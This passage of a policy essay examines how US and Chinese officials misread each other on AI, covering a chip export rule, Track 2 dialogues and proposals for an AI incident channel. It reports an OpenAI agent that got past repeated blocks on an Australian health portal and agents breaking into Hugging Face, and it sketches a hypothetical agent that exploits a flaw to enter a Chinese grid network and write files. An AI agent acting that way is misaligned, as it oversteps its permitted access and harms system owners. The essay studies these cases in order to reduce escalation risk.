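Other Chinese writers recognize the divisions. Zhou points out that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", while foreign media reported that American forces had used generative AI to choose targets in operations against Iran. Zhou takes this as a sign of deep contradictions within the American government over who controls AI. But Zhou also reports that Bessent is pressing leading AI companies to put about 5% of their shares into a vehicle chosen by the government. If that happens, Chinese analysts will have a better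 reason to treat the companies and the state as one.

Americans make the same error about China. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* disputes the idea that all Chinese policy comes from Xi, or that officials fully control Chinese companies. Amodei's first essay refers to "CCP-associated projects", a label that can obscure how differently DeepSeek, Alibaba and a military laboratory might behave. Journalists also make this error, as in a Xataka headline that says China does not want to follow Anthropic and OpenAI, based on what experts said at a forum.

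An American who took DeepSeek's release policy as purely private would probably also be wrong, because China's government has far more power over its companies than Washington normally uses over American ones. But CSET warns that companies' interests may diverge from those of their home state. An analyst has to establish how far they diverge for each company and each act.

### Measures meant for a home audience

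In 2017 China's State Council sent Chinese ministries and provincial governments a published plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. US technology and defence circles noticed the plan immediately, and a sponsored article by a defence contractor and a think tank compared the moment with the space race.

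This is the best documented case of foreigners taking a domestic measure as a challenge, but it was only partly a misreading. The plan did state a large ambition, and Americans were right to see one. They were wrong if they assumed that Beijing had written it for an American audience or that China was bound to reach the goal. Qian thinks Americans still confuse Chinese ambitions with achievements, which makes them feel that China is always about to overtake them.

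There is no equally clear case of Chinese officials making this error about an American measure. The November chip rule might be a weaker example. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a news article carried by bdnews24.com, describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling to show it is cracking down" after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, which suggests the department had American critics in mind. China's commerce ministry objected to the rule, but it would have objected whoever the audience was, so its protest does not show that Chinese officials took the timing as a message.

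### The week of 16 November

The rule and the Shenzhen summit fell in the same week, so Chinese officials had to make sense of both at once.

| Date | American acts | Chinese acts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | The Commerce Department releases the chip rule | *Qiushi* publishes its warning about AI |
| 18 November | Trump arrives in Shenzhen | Xi breaks with custom to greet Trump at the airport, with a hug |
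| 19 November | The rule is due to take effect; Trump calls Xi a friend | Xi says that disagreements should not escalate |
| 20 November | Bessent praises the military AI understanding and defends the chip limits | |

Earlier that week, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The *Qiushi* essay cannot have been a response to the rule, because it went online at 9 a.m. in Beijing, before the 16 November working day began in Washington.

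The contrast would make sense if a hardline faction were acting against a friendly president. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said officials in Beijing attributed the latest controls to divisions in the US administration. She advised Xi's team to negotiate with the friendlier parts of it. Bessent had said he disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips, but he played down their differences on 20 November.

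But it is unclear which part of the administration was friendly. The Commerce Department's export bureau says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Bessent, who heads the Treasury, also leads the AI dialogue. A Chinese official who blamed Commerce and counted on the Treasury would have been right that the administration was divided but wrong about who wanted what. It is unknown whether anyone in Beijing made that mistake. Garcia Herrero was describing Chinese thinking from outside, and the export bureau may have had its own reasons for attributing the rule to others.

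Beijing professor Cui Fan's explanation of the rule is that Washington wants to manage risks with China and keep its lead. The rule could also have been a bargaining move, since Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Xi, according to bdnews24.com. Cui's explanation is simpler and fits the week better. A bargaining move would be expected to come with an offer to relax the rule in return for something, and neither government has reported one. Bessent instead said after the summit that the limits on remote access would stay.

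Xi's welcome is just as hard to interpret. A government that wanted to delay further controls would have welcomed Trump warmly whether or not it trusted him. Trump spoke of "a very special relationship" and said that the two countries would never have a problem while he and Xi were in charge. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the summit the two leaders' friendliest meeting of 2026, but warned against "excessive illusions" because it would not change Washington's decision to compete.

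Chinese officials will learn more from the licensing decisions that follow than from the rule's timing or the friendly tone in Shenzhen. Suppliers have a 90-day transition period, and the Commerce Department is taking comments until 19 January. If the department then grants licences for ordinary commercial computing and refuses them for military users, the American claim to be protecting national security will look more credible. If it refuses nearly everyone, Chinese officials will have better evidence for calling the policy containment.

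## Unofficial dialogues, surveys and exercises, and the remedies proposed

Delegates to official talks rarely publish what they thought the other side meant. Participants in unofficial dialogues are freer to ask the other side what it means, and a few have later described how the answers corrected something they had wrongly believed. Nearly all of these accounts are by Americans.

### Beliefs corrected in unofficial dialogues

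The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University brings together former officials, retired officers and academics. Its best-known publications are its glossaries. Its clearest correction of a misreading is still the one Meserole described, in which an exchange of memos undercut the argument that the other country did not understand how AI fails. Edelman told Brookings in 2026 that people in Beijing now say the technology is moving faster than even their own government can follow. His account is evidence against assuming that Chinese leaders feel fully in control of AI. Hass added that progress over the seven years had been "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden gains. One unproductive session is therefore poor evidence that the other side has lost interest.

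A different group met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the time of the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop interviewed two of the Americans for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*: Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who stayed anonymous. The group worked through invented scenarios and case studies. It had developed definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and the Americans hoped to finish a set of testing standards in Thailand.

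Shanahan said the two sides had been "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons because the Chinese defined them differently. Each side had been giving its own meaning to the other's words, and they understood the difference only after both had "put things down in print". Translation was part of the problem, since the Americans might say "system" where the Chinese term was translated as "platform". Shanahan's account fits the narrow definition that China had submitted to the UN.

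The anonymous official said the Chinese had wanted to discuss broad principles, but the scenarios were "a big eye-opener" that persuaded them to go into detail. This changed their view of whether principles would be enough in an accident, not their view of American intentions, so it was not a second correction of a misreading in the sense used here.

The same official also described a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese participant proposed a "75% safety level". When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he asked whether the loss would be "one dead American". The official thought the participant might have been joking. If he was, any American who took the remark as contempt for American lives misread him, but only he could say whether it was a joke.

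The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists, including the Canadian Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, to negotiate joint public statements. In Beijing in March 2024 they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", as quoted by Ruhl. Americans who thought no serious Chinese scientist worried about extreme risks were wrong, as were Chinese officials who thought only Americans did. But the scientists' statement was a poor guide to what American participants should expect in Geneva, judging by how participants described that meeting.

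That contrast shows the main objection to using unofficial dialogues as evidence. People who volunteer for a meeting about AI dangers probably worry about them more than their colleagues do. They also have no authority. Edelman said that a Track 2 meeting can never have more access than an official one, although it may produce better ideas because officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and "50-page studies". Chinese participants may have less room to depart from official positions, particularly if they work at a military university. When such a participant repeats the government's line, the Americans cannot easily tell whether he believes it.

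It is also unclear how much of what participants learn reaches their governments. The Americans who went to Thailand met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to report back. One participant said that former officials can debrief old colleagues "over a beer", and that "you hope the same thing happens on the Chinese side". The anonymous official also assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans. He did not mind, because a report to Chinese intelligence would get the American message to Beijing faster.

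### What each side says it expects

Unlike dialogues, surveys could show how common a belief is. The most relevant one is the 2024 study by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, but it surveyed the public about foreign policy in general. To measure misreading among AI experts, researchers would have to ask American experts what Chinese developers and officials intend, ask those developers and officials the same question about themselves, and compare the answers.

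Interviews like those by Qian and by Sheehan and Zhuang come closer to reaching the right people. They show that a view exists, but not how many people hold it.

Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that some influential Chinese were privately interested in a slowdown bears on Bessent's remark of 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the remark and urges Washington to ask Beijing outright whether it would. Bessent may have been right, since China's published position puts development first and no Chinese official had offered to pause. But his prediction also gave Americans a reason to reject a pause, which the administration already opposed, and nobody had tested it by making China an offer.

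Some Chinese statements contain similar untested beliefs. Around the start of September, a post from the state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions for talks. Washington should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from technological competition, and should first prove that any rules apply equally to American companies. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, replies that Washington had already restricted American models more than Chinese ones, for instance by exempting Chinese open-weight models from its framework for reviewing new models.

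The post may reflect a mistaken belief that American companies faced no restrictions. But Washington has kept the framework of restrictions secret, so a Chinese reader could not check how strict it was. The post may instead have been written by people who knew about the restrictions and wanted to embarrass Washington anyway.

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese company Huawei, has publicly wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the type of risk that worries Americans. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel it too, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). An American could take this as an excuse for racing, but someone who sincerely thought the danger was remote would also say it. The remark therefore gives some support to Sullivan's view that the Chinese in Geneva meant what they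 said.

### A role-play about an accident

The Thailand group's scenarios included a tabletop exercise, in which players act out decisions in an invented crisis. This one involved two countries, called Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hit the other's plane and killed the pilot, and the weapon's owner had to show that an algorithm had gone wrong and that nobody had meant to kill anyone.

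According to the anonymous official, the players quickly recognised that in a tense relationship "nobody's going to believe either side". Each would assume the other had acted on purpose unless it had done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency beforehand. Neither government would let the other lead an inquiry into its own weapon, so the players began to draft standards for how to investigate the cause and how to assure the other country that the weapon would stay out of service until engineers had fixed it.

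This is the most direct evidence of how Americans and Chinese might interpret an AI accident, but it is one American's recollection. It does not show whether the Chinese players were more suspicious than the Americans, or what would have changed their minds. In a better exercise, the organisers would secretly assign one team an accident or an attack, as Quek assigned resolve to his players, and ask the other team to record which it thought more likely after each message. This would show which messages misled people.

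### Remedies for the negotiating table

The agreed agenda that Hass recommends would have saved time in Geneva, and it might have kept Americans from taking the Chinese complaint about chips as an ambush. It would not have settled that dispute, but an agenda takes little enough effort to be worth having for those benefits. The CCTV post suggests one item, a list of "genuine" threats, which would let both sides discuss safety without first settling their dispute over competition.

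The evidence for written definitions is better. Shanahan and Meserole, who took part in different dialogues, both describe false beliefs that ended after the two sides exchanged papers. Both are Americans who had spent years on the work, so they had reason to remember it as useful. Still, Shanahan describes the mistake, the remedy and the result, and there is no account that complete for the other proposals for meetings. Definitions would not, however, have settled the disagreement over how many autonomous weapons to ban.

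The evidence for matching delegations is weak. The 2026 talks, with matched leaders, produced more than the Geneva talks did, but much else had changed by then, including the break-ins by AI agents and the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. Having specialists who can discuss testing is probably more important than who leads each delegation.

An exchange of testing methods would be more reassuring if one side went first. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Americans begin with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and then take Chinese questions. It quotes Helen Toner of CSET, who thinks that honestly showing what Americans are observing is "a huge way to influence China". A government that had invented its safety worries to hold China back would be less willing to expose an American company's failure in detail, so the briefing would be fairly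 good evidence that the American worries were sincere. Chinese officials could still wonder what the Americans had left out. Nobody has reported whether such a briefing took place.

People who favour these measures disagree about whether trust has to come first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, said that the substance of the talks "will come only after mutual trust is built", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Edelman describes seven years of useful discussion based on mutual interest without mutual trust. His experience is some evidence that trust need not come first, but unofficial participants risk much less than governments when they misjudge each other. An incident channel would have to work between governments when their relations are at their worst.

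### Designs for an incident channel

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes the planned channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. The channel includes no verification or enforcement and leaves the balance of AI power unchanged, which makes it easy to accept. But this also makes joining weak evidence of good intentions, since a hostile government would lose little by joining too.

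Ruhl's 2024 proposal borrows from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to use it to report nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. Under Ruhl's proposal, Washington and Beijing would similarly report AI incidents, and perhaps also large training runs and new military AI systems, over a new or existing line. Advance notice of training runs would reveal far more about each country's progress than an accident report, so it would be much harder to negotiate.

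In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose handling notification through a standing dialogue modelled on the two countries' agreement for military safety at sea. Its participants would also write shared definitions, exchange routine information and review each incident afterwards. The reviews would be useful because they would show each government whether it had interpreted the other correctly.

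The most specific proposal comes from Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour "endangers human life or property" and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The channel would carry only technical facts. The two governments would use other channels for disputes about blame and for attacks that one government clearly attributes to the other.

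Under one option, the State Department would run the American end of the channel with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and China's foreign ministry would run the Chinese end with the internet regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because governments tend to cut military contacts first when they quarrel. They also want the two sides to exchange routine messages so that the staff at each end know one another. The existing military telephone link is a poor substitute because calls require 48 hours' notice.

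All of these designs assume that the government sending a warning knows what happened, but Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that it may not. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and bills that would require it have stalled in Congress. The testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has broad authority over its companies but divides oversight of AI among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and other bodies. Triolo told VOA that both governments would need compulsory domestic reporting before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

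Bessent's description also leaves unclear who would report some incidents. In his November speech, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, he said that each side would notify the other of serious incidents involving "its" models. If criminals in a third country modified a Chinese open model and used it to attack a bank, Beijing and Washington could each reasonably think that someone else was responsible for reporting it.

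### An American agent in a Chinese power grid

Australia has already had an incident similar to those the channel is meant to handle. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine bypassed repeated blocks on a government statistics portal. OpenAI noticed in August. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported that the company emailed a public mailbox, which staff checked once a day, on 10 September, 84 days after the first access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the Australian government had not detected the breach itself and that an investigation will examine why.

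Even after the email, ministers were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing 12 days later, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). In the same article, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dates the breach to July instead of June. Australia is an American ally, and nobody there seems to have suspected an attack by Washington.

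In a hypothetical case, an American company asks an unreleased agent to compare electricity prices across Chinese provinces. When a grid operator's public website blocks it, the agent finds a flaw, reaches the internal network, reads some files and writes others. An alarm goes off at 3 p.m. in China, which is 2 a.m. in Washington. The intrusion causes no blackout. The timetable below is more favorable than Australia's because it assumes the company notices the intrusion the same day.

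| Time after the alarm | What Chinese authorities know | What Americans know | An easy conclusion in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | An intruder is using computers rented from an American cloud company | Nothing | An American agency is spying |
| 3 hours | The intruder works at machine speed and has left files behind | An engineer sees odd activity and stops the test | The files are preparation for sabotage |
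| 6 hours | The activity has stopped | The company's lawyers are deciding whom to tell | The attacker has finished, or knows it has been seen |
| 12 hours | National leaders have a first report | A White House official hears of it from the company | Washington is silent because it is guilty |

Each of these conclusions is wrong but reasonable given the available facts. American officials could make their own mistake during the same hours. If Chinese cyber units went on alert and began probing American networks for the source, American officials would see hostile activity with no apparent cause.

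The investigation could also take longer than the table allows if the guardrails of hosted AI models blocked analysis of real attack commands, as they did at Hugging Face, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

How much harm the silence does depends on what Chinese officials believe about American law. Suppose they at first think an accident and an attack equally likely, and expect Washington to stay silent for 12 hours in 95% of attacks. If they know that companies don't have to report, they might expect the same silence after 90% of accidents, so it would barely change their estimate. If they assume that Washington watches its laboratories closely, they might expect it after only 20% of accidents, so it would make an attack seem much more likely.

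Suppose, again with invented percentages, that Washington would send a bare denial after 90% of accidents and 80% of attacks. It would send a detailed technical account after 60% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. The figure for accidents is not higher because some companies would not hand over the data in time. The table shows how likely Beijing would think an accident was after receiving each message.

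| What Chinese officials assume | After 12 hours of silence | If a bare denial follows | If a detailed account follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington often doesn't know what its companies' agents do | 49% | 52% | 85% |
| Washington nearly always knows | 17% | 19% | 56% |

In the lower row, officials who have made one mistake about American law still estimate a 44% chance of an attack after receiving the best message Washington can send. The two countries could prevent that mistake by explaining their reporting rules to each other in a calm month. Washington could also send a first message within an hour of learning anything, even if it could report only that an American company's agent might be involved and when to expect the next update.

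The detailed account would need facts that Chinese engineers could check against their own records:

- the addresses the agent connected from, and the times
- every file it read or wrote, and any passwords it obtained
- the flaw it used to get in
- when the company stopped it, and whether any copies are still running
- what the company does not yet know

Disclosing the flaw is the most persuasive item. A spy agency that wanted to return would lose its way in, so an attacker would give up more by disclosing the flaw than an honest sender would. OpenAI did the same for Australia. But the disclosure also confirms that Americans now know how to enter a Chinese power company, and a suspicious official might wonder what else the agent had found. Washington would also worry about describing an unreleased model to a rival. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it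 protects sensitive information.

The message might never leave Washington, because an intrusion that damages nothing and endangers nobody is probably not an incident under Elmgren and Koh's definition, although Triolo's trigger of unauthorised access would cover it. Elmgren and Koh's rule about adversarial events creates a second problem. If Beijing has already decided that the intrusion was an American attack, it may think the channel no longer applies, just when a technical explanation would be most useful. The governments could avoid both problems by agreeing to treat any unexplained intrusion by an AI agent into critical infrastructure as an incident until they have established its cause.

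Staffing could also stop the message. It would arrive in Beijing at about 3 a.m., when a diplomat on night duty could translate it but might not understand it. The engineers who could check it work for a grid company that may never have heard of the channel. The Korea Times column also proposes direct channels for companies and researchers. These could save hours, though a power company might well mistake an unexpected email from an American laboratory for part of the attack.

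Finally, Beijing might not answer, as happened in several earlier crises. LaRoche was writing about cases like this in an article, quoted by The Straits Times, that called a hotline "a step in the right direction". An automatic acknowledgement would at least tell Washington that the message had arrived. The governments could agree in advance that sending one concedes nothing about blame, so a duty officer could do it without waiting for the leadership.

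American officials would face an equally hard test if the roles were reversed. If a Chinese company's agent entered an American water system, many in Washington would assume that the Party had ordered it or at least knew, even though the company might not yet have told any of the Chinese bodies that share responsibility for AI. Americans who, like Schaefer, expected Beijing to go silent after a serious incident would learn little from its silence, because they would expect it after an accident as well as after an attack.
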